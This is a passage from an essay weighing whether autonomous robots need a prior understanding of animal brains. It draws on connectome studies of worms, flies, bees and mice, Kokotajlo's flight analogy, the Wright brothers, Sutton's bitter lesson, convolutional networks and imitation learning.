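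The researchers simulated the network to predict responses from its wiring. They used the number of synapses as the strength of each connection, and gene activity to estimate whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. Neurons with stronger predicted responses did tend to respond more. But the simulation predicted the size of each response poorly, with an R² below zero, which means its predictions were worse than giving every pair of neurons the average response.

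One reason is that anatomy does not show what a connection does. The neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY with one chemical, but excites it overall by releasing another. When a computer chose the best strength for each existing connection, and whether it excited or inhibited, the forecast improved but was still poor.

Some of the missing signals travelled outside synapses. Neurons can release neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that drift through the surrounding fluid to other cells. Activating a neuron called RID produced strong responses in three types of neuron that it doesn't connect to directly. Those responses were weak or absent in mutant worms that could not release neuropeptides normally. The team found 53 pairs of neurons that seemed to communicate only this way.

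The experiment has limits. The worms were held still, and the engineered strain crawled slowly even when free to move, at about 0.02 millimetres a second compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms. The simulation also relied on assumptions about timing that may be wrong. But some neurons with direct synapses between them showed no reliable response, and that finding does not depend on the simulation.

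The measured signals predicted the worm's spontaneous brain activity better than the wiring did, and modellers have begun to use them. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) compares the signals with a simulation of the neurons that control forward and backward crawling. Without stimulation, the simulated network settles into a state that favours forward crawling.

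Biologists can explain particular reflexes, such as how a touch on the head makes the worm back away. They can make some predictions about the nervous system as a whole, but cannot yet explain how its parts produce the worm's behaviour. This gap strongly supports the ignorance premise if understanding means a complete account of an animal.

### The fly: how a ring of neurons keeps a heading

*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) maps the brain of a female fruit fly, which has 139,255 neurons, about 460 times as many as the worm, and 54.5 million synapses between them. A companion study sorted the neurons into more than 8,400 types. Where the map overlapped with an earlier partial map of another fly, the strong connections largely agreed, so the map should be useful for studying other fruit flies too.

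A fly needs to know which way it is facing, even in the dark. In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman recorded activity in a ring-shaped structure in the middle of a fly's brain while the fly walked on a ball. Roughly fifty compass neurons divide the ring among them. Only the neurons in one part of the ring were active at a time, and when the fly turned, this bump of activity moved around the ring, tracking the fly's heading.

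The circuit does three things:

1. It holds the bump in place. Active neurons excite others nearby, through loops of connections, and cause inhibition of those further away. One bump therefore keeps itself going and suppresses any rival.
2. It shifts the bump when the fly turns. Two other groups of neurons copy the bump and send it back to the ring, one group slightly clockwise and the other slightly anticlockwise. They balance when the fly walks straight. During a turn, a signal that reflects the turning speed strengthens one group, which pulls the bump round.
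3. It corrects the bump. Neurons that respond to visual landmarks connect to the ring through synapses that change with experience, so a familiar view can pull the bump back to the right place.

The shifting step adds up turning speed over time. If *θ* is the heading and *ω* the turning speed, then

*θ*(*t*) = *θ*(0) + ∫ *ω* d*t*

Small errors also add up. If the circuit overestimates every turn by 2 per cent, its heading will be off by 72 degrees after ten full turns in the same direction, so the fly needs landmarks to correct it.

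Researchers have tested these steps by interfering with them. In 2017 Sung Soo Kim and colleagues used light to create a second bump. The original disappeared and the new one stayed, as the theory predicts. That year, two teams also identified neurons that shift the bump, and the connectome later showed the offset connections in detail. Theorists had proposed a ring of this kind in the 1990s to explain how rats keep track of their heading, so researchers knew what to look for.

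Two teams reported in 2024 how the fly uses its compass to steer. Certain neurons compare the heading with another pattern of activity, which represents the direction the fly is trying to go. The turning command is roughly proportional to

sin(goal direction − heading)

The fly's steering signal is zero when the fly faces its goal and strongest when the goal is directly to one side. Researchers can therefore explain how a fly holds a course, and simulations of the circuit also hold a course. Researchers know much less about how the fly chooses its course.

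Researchers have also made progress on the muscles. *Sensory processing by motoneurons* (2018) notes that researchers usually treated the system that drives a fly's wings as a "black box". Its simulation suggests that a single motor neuron can combine visual signals with the timing of the wingbeat to adjust the power of a wing muscle. This hypothesis covers one part of flight control, but experimenters can test it.

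### Has anyone emulated a fly's brain?

*Neurokernel* (2016), which describes software for simulating the whole fly brain, argues that scientists must understand simpler brains before they can build successful models of the human one. *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain* (2019) simulated 20,089 fly neurons, but had to predict the connections between them from their shapes.

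Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, could use the real connectome. They gave each neuron a voltage *V* that rises when excitatory signals arrive and leaks back towards its resting value:

*τ* d*V*/d*t* = *V*<sub>rest</sub> − *V* + input

Here *τ* sets how quickly the voltage leaks away. When *V* reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a spike and resets. The input from another neuron depends on how many synapses connect the two and whether that other neuron excites or inhibits.

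| Part of the model | Basis |
|---|---|
| Which neurons connect, and by how many synapses | Measured in one fly |
| Whether a neuron excites or inhibits | Predicted by software from microscope images |
| Threshold, leak and signal delay | Assumed to be the same for every neuron |
| Strength of a single synapse | One value chosen for the whole brain |
| Neuropeptides, electrical synapses and learning | Left out |

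When the researchers activated the simulated sugar-sensing neurons, the motor neuron that helps extend the fly's mouthparts fired. They checked many of the model's predictions about feeding and grooming against experiments, and about nine in ten were right. This looks much better than the worm result, but the test was easier. Shiu's team mostly tested whether particular neurons would respond or affect a behaviour, whereas Randi and colleagues compared the sizes of responses across the worm's whole head.

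In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walked, groomed itself and fed, and promoted it as an embodied emulation of a whole brain. Eon had connected Shiu's model to an existing simulation of a fly's body. The connectome behind the model stops at the neck, so it lacks the nerve cord circuits that coordinate the legs. Eon used the activity of a few of the brain's output neurons to direct movement controllers that engineers had developed separately.

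The fly's smooth walking is therefore not evidence that the simulated brain can coordinate six legs. The brain model also relies on all the assumptions in the table, and a video cannot show whether its neurons behave like those of a living fly. "Emulation" is too strong a word for a real wiring diagram with simplified neurons and a borrowed system for moving the body. Newer connectomes include the nerve cord, so later simulations may need to borrow less.

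### The bee: adding up the journey

To find its way home by path integration, a bee needs a compass, a measure of distance and a memory. In 2017 Thomas Stone, Barbara Webb, Stanley Heinze and colleagues published a circuit model based on recordings from tropical sweat bees, relatives of the honeybee. They found neurons that respond to the direction of polarised light in the sky, which serves as a compass, and others that respond to the scene moving past, which indicates speed.

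In the model, each memory cell has a preferred direction *φ*. For each leg of the journey, with length *d* and direction *θ*, the cell adds the part of the leg that lies in its direction:

*M*(*φ*) = Σ *d* cos(*θ* − *φ*)

In the earlier example of a flight 300 metres east and 400 metres north, the east cell's total is 300, the north cell's is 400 and the north-east cell's is about 495. The cells for the opposite directions have the same totals with a minus sign, which in a real neuron would mean activity below its normal level. The pattern would peak at 500 metres, about 37 degrees east of north, and home is in the opposite direction. To steer, the circuit compares this pattern with the bee's current heading and turns the bee towards the better match.

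The model guided both a simulated agent and a robot home. In 2022 two teams also found that fly neurons add up directions in much the same way to work out which way the fly is travelling. The model is a detailed, working explanation, but the memory at its centre is still a hypothesis, because Stone's team inferred the memory cells from the anatomy and had not recorded them storing a journey in a flying bee.

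### The mouse and the rat

No one has a complete connectome of a mammal's brain. The largest combined study of wiring and activity so far is MICrONS, whose main results appeared in April 2025. Researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons in the visual cortex of one mouse while it watched videos. They then sliced a cubic millimetre of the same tissue, roughly a five-hundredth of the mouse's brain, and imaged it with electron microscopes. They used software to trace more than 200,000 cells and about 523 million synapses in the images.

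Because the team had recorded the neurons' activity and mapped their wiring, it could look for rules relating the two. Neurons that respond to similar visual features were more likely to be connected than their positions alone would predict, even when they were in different visual areas. Inhibitory neurons were also selective in their targets instead of suppressing everything nearby. These rules are a step towards explaining how the cortex processes images, but they don't explain how the mouse decides how to act on what it sees. People also still had to correct the software's tracing of most of the long fibres by hand.

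In 2024, Diego Aldarondo, Bence Ölveczky and colleagues built a virtual rat to study movement in real ones. They filmed real rats from several angles and recorded neurons in the motor cortex and the striatum, two brain areas involved in movement. They then trained an artificial network with reinforcement learning to make a simulated rat body copy the filmed movements.

The network had to solve what engineers call inverse dynamics, the problem of finding the forces that will produce a desired movement. Activity inside the trained network predicted the activity of the real rats' neurons better than any measurement of the rats' movements did. Aldarondo's team concluded that the two brain areas may help solve the same problem.

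This is impressive because the researchers trained the network only to move the body and compared it with the brain recordings afterwards. But the virtual rat copied movements from films, so it never had to decide where to go or why. Similar activity in the network and the brain also doesn't prove that they use the same procedure.

### Whether a matching network is an explanation

Some scientists doubt that networks like the virtual rat's explain anything. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued in 2023 that artificial networks can predict the brain's responses to images while recognising objects differently, for example by relying more on texture than on shape. A good match could come from features that both systems happen to pick up. Bowers and his colleagues want modellers to run experiments that change one thing at a time and could prove a model wrong.

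A 2022 study by Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete gives reason for caution about using artificial networks to explain the brain. Rats have grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced places as the animal moves around. Earlier studies had reported that artificial networks develop similar cells when they learn path integration (tracking position from one's own movement), which seemed to explain why brains have them. Schaeffer's team trained more than 11,000 networks, and most learned the task. But grid cells appeared only with particular design choices that had little basis in biology, so the modellers had largely built in the result they hoped to explain.

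In 2019, Tim Lillicrap and Konrad Kording argued that a trained network with millions of weights may have no short description that a person could follow, but that scientists can still understand its architecture, the goal of its training and the rule by which it learns. If brains are similar, they argued, researchers should look for those things instead of trying to describe what every neuron does. Jonas and Kording raise the same possibility in their chip study, where they note that even networks people have built are hard to understand.

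Research on the fly's visual system offers some support for this view. In 2024 Janne Lappalainen, Srinivas Turaga and colleagues built a network from the measured wiring of the fly's motion-detecting circuits, without knowing the strengths of the synapses. They trained it to detect motion in videos. Its simulated neurons, including the cells known to detect motion in particular directions, then responded much as real ones had in 26 earlier studies. These responses could not have been predicted from the wiring or the task alone.

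A matching network is most useful as an explanation when researchers use it to test a definite idea, such as whether a particular wiring could detect motion, and least useful when they fit it directly to recordings. A model published with the MICrONS results was trained on recordings from several mice and could predict very well how neurons in a new mouse would respond, even to types of image not used in its training. Scientists can run experiments on the model that would take too long on a mouse, but they then have to explain the model. As Krakauer and colleagues point out, describing neural activity is different from knowing how it causes behaviour.

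### From holding a course to using a hand

The ignorance premise is false for several control functions but true for the combination that gives an animal general autonomy. Nobody can explain how even a fly's brain manages a whole day of feeding, resting, courting and escaping.

| Control function | Best-studied example | What scientists can do |
|---|---|---|
| Locate a sound | Barn owl | Explain the circuit |
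| Hold a heading and steer towards a goal direction | Fruit fly | Explain the circuit and simulate it |
| Find the way home | Bee | Explain most of it and build a version that works |
| Learn to avoid a smell | Fruit fly | Explain the main steps |
| Coordinate the whole body | Rat | Predict some neural activity and test ideas about what it computes |
| Choose between many goals | None | Identify some influences, such as hunger |
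| Learn a new skill from a few attempts | None | Predict parts of the behaviour |
| Handle varied objects | Monkeys and people | Predict hand movements from neural activity |

Scientists can describe most of the explained functions with a few numbers, such as a heading or a distance, which makes it easier to propose a procedure and look for it. Krakauer and colleagues describe another case, a fish that senses objects with its own electric field. When a neighbour's field has the same frequency, the fish changes its own frequency to avoid jamming. Researchers have traced that response from the sense organs to the motor output.

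Choosing between goals is harder to describe. Hunger changes how strongly a fly's neurons respond to food, and a threat can interrupt almost anything the fly is doing. These findings explain particular switches in behaviour, but not how an animal compares a distant meal with a nearby danger, or gives up on a plan and makes another.

Neuroscientists partly understand simple learning from a few trials. When a fly smells something and gets a shock, a small share of the neurons in its smell-memory centre are active. Neurons that release dopamine then weaken the synapses through which those cells make the fly more likely to approach. One pairing can be enough to make it avoid the smell. But no one has a comparable account of how the brain carries a skill over to a new object, as when a person who has opened one unfamiliar jar can usually open another with a different lid.

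Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, report on a workshop where neuroscientists and engineers listed their open questions, including how brain-inspired mechanisms could let a machine keep learning throughout its life. Fellous and colleagues say neuroscience already has massive datasets on wiring, neural activity and behaviour, but needs theories to make sense of them.

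The most important gap for robots may be in understanding how people control their hands. Scientists can record neurons in the motor cortex of a paralysed person and predict the intended movement well enough for the person to control a robotic arm. But nobody can yet explain how the cortex, the spinal cord and the sense of touch work together when someone finds a key in a pocket and turns it the right way round.

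## Whether building something requires understanding nature's version

The gaps in neuroscience delay autonomous robots only if engineers must understand nature's version of something before they can build their own.

### Why brains would look mysterious anyway

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), attacked a whole family of arguments that start from how complicated the brain is. He was writing about AI powerful enough to transform society, but his reasoning applies equally to robots:

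1. Evolution usually produces designs that are complicated, efficient and hard for people to understand.
2. It does so even when a simple, less efficient design would be good enough for human purposes.
3. The brain would therefore look mysterious whether or not a simple machine could match it.
4. An observation that people should expect in either case says almost nothing about which case is true.
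5. So the mystery of the brain is almost no evidence that the machine will be hard to build.

The argument depends mostly on its second step, which Kokotajlo supports with several differences between animals and machines. A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy and make birth and movement harder, so natural selection favours clever ways of saving neurons. An animal that needed ten times as long to learn would probably be eaten first, so animals inherit instincts. Selection also acts on variations among millions of individuals over millions of generations, which makes complicated refinements easy to produce. It favours a capable brain only if the brain's owner wants to survive and reproduce, and much of the brain's complexity may be there to produce those wants.

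An engineer with a large computer and plenty of training data can ignore the first two constraints. The last point supports Kokotajlo's argument less when the goal is general autonomy. A robot that lives unsupervised for months also has to keep itself charged, avoid damage and stick to its owner's goals, so it may need some equivalent of the mechanisms that make an animal want things.

### How far the mystery should change anyone's mind

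Bayes' rule shows what the argument depends on. Let *S* mean that a fairly simple design is enough for general autonomy, and *M* that the brain looks mysterious to scientists. Then

P(*S* | *M*) = P(*M* | *S*) × P(*S*) ÷ [P(*M* | *S*) × P(*S*) + P(*M* | not *S*) × P(not *S*)]

Kokotajlo gives no numbers, so the ones below are only illustrations. They all start from even odds that a simple design is enough.

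| Chance of a mysterious brain if a simple design is enough | Chance of a mysterious brain if it is not | Probability of a simple design after seeing the mystery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The first row represents Kokotajlo's view. One possible argument for it is that nervous systems can do simple things in ways that are hard to understand. Steven Byrnes's *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* gives the example of a cluster of about thirty neurons in lobsters and related animals that produces a steady rhythm. Biologists have its wiring diagram and have studied it for decades, but still can't fully explain how the rhythm arises. A programmer can produce one with a single line of code, such as sin(2π*ft*), where *f* is the frequency and *t* the time. Jonas and Kording's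 microprocessor was also hard to understand using the methods of neuroscience, although students learn how it works.

The third row fits the view that scientists usually find simple solutions where they exist. The barn owl's method of locating sounds and the fly's compass are both simple enough to describe in a paragraph, and theorists had thought of each before experimenters found it in the animal. If there were an equally simple way to choose between many goals, somebody might have thought of it by now.

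But researchers started with functions they could describe in a few numbers, so their successes are a biased sample. A simple design that works in a robot may also be nothing like the brain's, and then studying the brain would never reveal it. The second row seems roughly right, so the mystery of how the brain works is weak evidence that autonomous robots are hard to build, though slightly stronger evidence than Kokotajlo allows.

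The strong version of the argument depends on something like the last row. To go from even odds to near certainty that no simple design will work, a person would have to believe that scientists would almost certainly understand the brain already if a simple design existed. Even that would not establish the necessity premise, because an automatic search can produce a design too complicated for anyone to explain.

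### What the Wright brothers took from birds

Kokotajlo's main example is flight. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, although a sceptic in the 1890s could have pointed out that nobody knew how birds soared without flapping or how they steered, and that birds were the only proof that anything heavy could fly. According to a history that Kokotajlo quotes, flapping flight still lacks a comprehensive aerodynamic theory.

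He thinks the aeroplane was invented when it was because engines had become powerful enough for their weight, though insight and experiment determined who invented it. He guessed that aeroplanes appeared soon after engines matched bird muscle in power for their weight, then had an assistant collect the historical figures, which fitted his guess.

Wilbur Wright thought the main obstacle to flight was balancing and steering the machine, and he considered every other difficulty minor. In *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, a lecture he gave in 1901 while still working on the problem, he said that people already knew how to build good enough wings and light enough engines. Nearly eight years earlier, a machine weighing 8,000 pounds had lifted itself off the ground, but its builders could not balance or steer it. Wright may have overrated the problem he was working on, but a machine that could lift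 its own weight and still not fly is good evidence for his view.

Kokotajlo could reply that even better engines would have made a cruder design possible. His example was a U-shaped craft with a rotor on each tip and a low centre of gravity to keep it upright, but he later withdrew it because a low centre of gravity doesn't stabilise such a craft. Extra power makes some problems easier, but someone still has to solve the problem of control.

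Birds gave the Wrights encouragement and an idea about control. Orville recalled, in *In Their Own Words*, that a book on ornithology revived their interest in flight in the spring of 1899. If a bird could stay up on still wings without muscular effort, they saw no reason why a person couldn't. In 1900 Wilbur wrote that birds regain their balance by twisting the tips of their wings in opposite directions. The brothers built gliders with cables that twisted the wings in the same way, so one side lifted more than the other.

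They could not learn how much lift a wing would give by watching birds. They used the standard formula of the time, which the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Wright Story* gives as

lift = lift coefficient × air-pressure coefficient × wing area × speed²

The Wright brothers took their lift coefficient from tables by the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal, and their air-pressure coefficient, 0.005, from the engineer John Smeaton. According to NASA, their 1901 glider produced only a third of the lift they had predicted. In October 1901 Wilbur Wright wrote to the engineer Octave Chanute that he saw no good reason to use an air-pressure coefficient above 0.0033. That correction lowers the predicted lift to 66% of the original figure. The glider produced only about half of that, so something else had to be wrong too.

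The brothers built a wind tunnel and tested model wings of many shapes. One account by the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission says they found Lilienthal's tables largely correct but the curve of his wings inefficient, and designed a better one. The Commission's *The impact of the tunnel* gives more emphasis to inaccuracies in his data. In both accounts, the brothers found the problems by measuring air flowing over small pieces of metal, without learning anything about feathers or muscles.

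*Orville Wright*, a collection of quotations, includes his comparison of learning flight from a bird to learning magic from a magician. He says that once you know the trick, you notice things you had missed. Wilbur's letter about wing tips seems to conflict with this, since it suggests the brothers learned at least one trick by watching. But the comparison matches the history of the fly's compass, where the theory also came first.

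The Wrights therefore needed to understand a lot about lift and balance, but not much about birds. Their success refutes the claim that builders must first explain nature's version, but is compatible with the claim that they must understand the problem. Marr's three levels help explain the difference, because an engineer can know what problem an animal solves without knowing its procedure or its physical parts.

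### Whether autonomy is as clear a goal as flight

Flight was unusually convenient to study. The Wrights could test a model wing in a wind tunnel, measure its lift with a balance and try another shape the same afternoon. They could learn something useful about a full-sized machine from a small model, and anyone watching could see whether the full-sized machine flew.

General autonomy has no comparable quantity. A team could count how often a robot needs help per month in homes it has never seen, but each test takes months, and the result depends on which homes and chores the team picks. A robot that does well in fifty kitchens may fail in the next one because of a glass table. Engineers cannot build a small model of unfamiliar surroundings, because they would be familiar with whatever they built.

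The comparison also relies on a low standard of success. Aeroplanes can't land on a branch, find their own fuel or take off from a ploughed field. Kokotajlo uses such omissions to show that a flying machine can do without many of a bird's abilities. But an aeroplane does only one of the things a bird does, which makes it more like a robot with task autonomy. A robot with general autonomy would need the kind of variety that the aeroplane's designers left out.

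One objection to the comparison with flight is that flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, while only one species has evolved human intelligence, so flight is probably the easier problem. This is a fair point about human-level AI, but it is weaker for autonomous robots, because the ability to look after oneself in changing surroundings seems to have evolved more than once. Bees, octopuses and rats all have it, and their last common ancestor probably had a very simple nervous system at most.

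Flight shows that building something does not always require understanding nature's version. But it is only one case, and Kokotajlo himself calls it weak evidence. He would like to see a wider survey of inventions that have natural counterparts.

### Building without understanding

Brains are evidence that general autonomy can arise without anyone understanding how to produce it. Natural selection produced them through copying, variation and survival, without a designer.

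This leaves open how much trial and error would be needed. Kokotajlo's imaginary sceptic notes that human brains took billions of generations to evolve, with billions of individuals in each, and no laboratory can run that many trials. But engineers have advantages over natural selection. They can measure which changes reduce an error and adjust a design in that direction, instead of waiting for a useful mutation to arise by chance, and they can start from ideas that already work.

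People have deliberately built things by blind search on a small scale. Byrnes describes a 1996 experiment in which Adrian Thompson had a computer evolve circuits on a reconfigurable chip until one could tell two tones apart. The final circuit used just 37 logic gates, apparently too few for the job. Not all of its transistors worked as on-off switches, and it seemed to exploit electrical interference between parts of the chip. Thompson did not try to explain in his paper how it worked.

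The circuit also behaved differently on other chips of the same model. It had come to depend on quirks of the chip on which it evolved, and nothing in the search prevented that. This is more worrying for robotics than the necessity premise. A team can build a working controller without understanding it, but may then be unable to predict where it will fail.

### Looking for the learning procedure

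Byrnes thinks the builder's job is much easier because learning shapes the brain as well as evolution. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, which he revised in January 2026, he proposes that more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume, made up of the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, starts out like an artificial network with random weights and becomes useful only through learning. In his account, the rest, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, works from birth and contains inborn reactions and drives.

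If so, someone who wants to build a machine like the brain should look for the procedure by which it learns, and can ignore most of what it ends up knowing. Artificial networks show how different in size the two can be. In its simplest form, their training repeats one rule for every weight:

new weight = old weight − *η* × slope of the error with respect to that weight

Here *η* is a small number that sets the step size. A student can learn the rule in an afternoon, but nobody can explain what most of GPT-3's weights do.

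Byrnes supports his hypothesis partly by pointing to brain wiring that looks random. The cerebellum has about 50 billion tiny neurons of one kind, and he doubts that a genome of less than a gigabyte could specify exactly what each one connects to. Genetically identical flies also differ in the wiring of their smell-memory centre. An animal can't use randomly varying connections sensibly until it has learned what they signal. Kurzweil made a similar argument against Allen from the size of the genome, but Byrnes also says which parts of the brain do the learning.

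Many scientists disagree with Byrnes. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker think the cortex contains modules that evolution has already shaped for particular jobs. Byrnes accepts that the learning procedure may need a complicated arrangement of parts, since one study divides the human cortex into 180 areas. He thinks scientists might work out the procedure within five, twenty or a hundred years, and objects mainly to people who are sure it will take centuries.

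Byrnes's argument is less helpful with animals like the honeybee, whose working life lasts a few weeks and which relies heavily on inborn behaviour, the part he finds hardest. He suggests that an instinct might help an animal in 500 situations and harm it in 499, so that there is no simple account of what the instinct is for. A robot builder could avoid some of this difficulty by specifying the robot's goals instead of copying an animal's instincts, but would still have to get those goals right for surroundings nobody has described in advance.

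Byrnes's position is closest to Hawkins's. Both think that building brain-like machines requires understanding the brain's main principles, but not a full account of its neurons. Byrnes's essays therefore count mostly against the pace premise. But the rule above also counts against the necessity premise, because Byrnes thinks biological neurons cannot carry out the standard method of applying it through many layers. Engineers use a learning procedure that probably isn't the brain's, and they did not have to wait for neuroscientists to discover how the brain learns.

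### The bitter lesson and its critics

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that AI researchers who built human knowledge into their systems repeatedly made progress at first, then lost to simpler methods that used more computation to search or learn. If building intelligent machines required an understanding of natural intelligence, systems that contained more of that understanding should have beaten those that contained less.

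The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same happened in Go about twenty years later. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods that did more computation beat methods that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton concludes that researchers should build in only general methods for discovering things, because the contents of minds are too complex to write down.

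Chess and Go are poor guides to robotics because their rules are exact and a computer can play millions of games against itself without breaking anything. Speech recognition is a better test because voices and accents vary and nobody can write down the rules. Sutton mainly objects to researchers who program machines according to how they *think* they think. His objection applies less clearly to neuroscience, since measurements of neurons could be more reliable than introspection.

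The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had led the Cog project, published *A Better Lesson* six days later. He replied that human ingenuity was still needed, but had moved to designing the structure of each network and labelling its examples. He also pointed out that one network mistook a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it for a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. People don't make that mistake because they can see that the sign is red under almost any light, an ability the network had not learned.

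Brooks also pointed out that the computers in self-driving cars used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. This affects both Kokotajlo's argument and Sutton's, because a small robot has to carry its battery and often its computer, so its designers cannot make the network ten times bigger whenever a problem proves hard.

*Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers first built a suitable front end for each, a fixed stage that prepares the raw signal for the network. It adds that robots have no such front end for touch.

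The front end of a speech system typically measures the sound 16,000 times a second, cuts it into overlapping frames of about 25 milliseconds (400 measurements each), and calculates each frame's energy in different frequency bands. Much of this technique came from telephone engineers, who wanted to fit more calls onto a wire and had to find out which parts of the signal a listener needs. They did this by testing how well people understood compressed speech, and did not have to know how the brain turns sound into words.

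Text is the weakest case for Brooks's description of all three front ends as simulating human physiology. A language model's front end splits writing into fragments called tokens, of which there are about 50,000 kinds, and turns each one into a list of numbers (12,288 of them in GPT-3). A program chooses the tokens by counting which fragments are common, and training sets the numbers. People designed this arrangement and invented writing, but neither amounts to simulating human physiology.

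Some front ends have also turned out to be temporary. A contributor to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) reported that networks with more layers could learn early processing steps that engineers used to set by hand. Since 2020, some speech systems have learned directly from the raw sound wave, although OpenAI's widely used Whisper still begins with frequency bands. A good front end seems to reduce the data and computation a system needs more often than it makes an otherwise impossible task possible.

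### From a cat's visual cortex to image recognition

Image recognition is the clearest case of engineers borrowing from the brain. From the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded single neurons in the visual cortex of cats, and later monkeys, while showing the animals bars and edges. Some neurons, which they called simple cells, responded to an edge at a particular angle in a particular place. Others, called complex cells, responded to an edge at a particular angle anywhere within a small area. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that a complex cell combines signals from several simple cells.

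In 1979 Kunihiko Fukushima presented a network that imitated this arrangement. It alternated layers of "S-cells", which detected a pattern in one place, with layers of "C-cells", which tolerated small shifts in its position. After several layers, the network could recognise a handwritten character even if it was shifted or slightly distorted. In the late 1980s Yann LeCun trained a network with a similar structure to read handwritten postcodes by calculating how each weight contributed to the final error.

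Engineers call these convolutional networks, after the operation they repeat. A small grid of weights *w* slides across the image, and at each position (*i*, *j*) the network calculates

output(*i*, *j*) = Σ *w*(*a*, *b*) × input(*i* + *a*, *j* + *b*)

where the sum covers every cell (*a*, *b*) of the small grid. If the weights describe a vertical edge, the output is large wherever the image contains one. The network uses the same weights everywhere, so once it has learned to detect an edge in one corner it can detect edges in all of them. A 3 × 3 grid needs only nine weights. Connecting every pixel of a 100 × 100 image to every cell of an output the same size would take 10,000 × 10,000, or 100 million. A further step, called pooling, combines neighbouring outputs and does roughly the job of the complex cells.

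Even Sutton accepts that modern vision networks keep convolution and a few built-in invariances, so that irrelevant details, such as a cat's position in the picture, don't change the answer. Brooks has a good point, because without these features early networks would have needed far more examples and computing power than anyone had.

Brooks goes too far when he calls convolutional networks a very detailed replication of complex parts of the brain. They leave out spikes, neuropeptides and nearly all the variety among neurons. Brooks himself notes that the eye sees sharply only near the centre of its view and has to dart about, whereas a convolutional network processes the whole picture at the same resolution. The network also copies one set of weights to every position, and no one has found a way for synapses in different parts of the brain to do that. A system can resemble the brain in many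 ways, of which only a few will matter, as Cronin (2014) observes in *It works like the brain. So?*, and Fukushima picked two that did.

Engineers built systems that recognise images without fully understanding how the brain does it. Hubel and Wiesel had described an early stage of visual processing, but nobody could explain how the later stages recognise a cat, and that is still largely true. The timing also counts against the idea that neuroscience was holding engineers back. They had the main biological clue by the early 1960s, but convolutional networks came to dominate image recognition only after 2012, once there were fast graphics processors and more than a million labelled pictures to train them on.

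Engineers have since found that they can do without much of what they borrowed. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google cut pictures into square patches and let a network learn for itself how the patches relate to one another. When trained on about a million images, the network did slightly worse than convolutional networks of similar size, but when trained on 300 million, it did as well or better. The design borrowed from the cat's brain had greatly reduced the amount of data needed, but it was not essential.

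### What a defender of the premise would have to show

The history of image recognition supports the idea that engineers can borrow from the brain without fully understanding it. A few facts about the brain and a lot of knowledge about images gave them a useful start, and they never needed a full explanation of sight. Autonomy could still be different, because there may be some principle that every self-reliant animal uses and that engineers will not discover on their own.

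According to Kokotajlo, a good argument that autonomous robots must wait for an understanding of the brain would name a particular property of brains, show that the machine needs it, and show that engineers won't find a way to provide it once they have enough computing power and training. A list of things brains do and machines don't is not enough, since the same kind of list existed for birds before people built airplanes.

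Kokotajlo's own example is learning from little data. A slow learner would make too many expensive mistakes in a job like running a company, and by the time it had enough experience, the job would have changed. If decades of research had failed to produce fast learners, and larger networks improved too slowly to catch up, that would be good reason to expect a long delay. Kokotajlo thought this was a good type of argument, but he had not checked its claims and suspected some were false.

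Later in 2021 a program called EfficientZero learned a set of Atari video games from about two hours of play each and beat the human benchmark score on more than half of them. That weakens the claim that fast learning was decades away, at least for games with a clear score and no risk of physical damage. The claim is still plausible for robots, because a household robot will meet jars, locks and pets it has never practised on and must learn about them without damaging the home.

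Anyone defending the necessity premise would still have to explain why only brain science could supply the missing ability. Allen and Greaves did not name any property of the brain that software must have. Hawkins names one, learning through movement, but he doesn't think engineers have to wait for it.

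## How robots learn to act without a model of the brain

Engineers used to write robot policies by hand, but they train many newer ones. Training requires examples for the policy to copy, a way to score its attempts, or both, but not knowledge of how an animal would produce the same movements.

### Copying what people did

In imitation learning, engineers train a policy to reproduce recorded demonstrations. For a robot arm, a person usually makes the recording by teleoperation, guiding the robot through the task while a computer stores the camera images and joint movements. The policy is a neural network with adjustable weights *θ*. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, give the training objective for a robot that also receives a written instruction *ℓ*:

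choose *θ* to maximise the average of log π<sub>*θ*</sub>(*a* | *o*, *ℓ*)

Here π<sub>*θ*</sub>(*a* | *o*, *ℓ*) is the probability the policy gives to the action *a* that the person took after the observation *o*. The logarithm is −0.69 if this probability is 0.5 and −0.11 if it is 0.9. Training raises the logarithm, which makes the policy more likely to do what the person did. The formula contains nothing about how the person decided.

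The person's brain still matters, because it produced the recorded movements, as human translators produced the phrases in Lanier's example.

### Why small errors grow

Suppose the gripper arrives directly above a cup in every demonstration, but the trained policy moves it two centimetres too far left. No demonstration includes this position, so the policy's next action is less reliable and may take the gripper even further away, a problem roboticists call compounding error.

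In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a limit on how much damage it can do. Let *T* be the number of decisions in the task, and let *ε* be the probability that the policy departs from the expert's choice in a situation typical of the demonstrations. Each bad decision costs at most 1. If the first error comes at decision *t*, the worst case is that every decision from then on is bad, which costs *T* − *t* + 1. Adding up the possibilities gives at most

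*ε* × [*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1] = *εT*(*T* + 1) ÷ 2

This is never more than the limit in their theorem:

expected extra cost ≤ *εT*²

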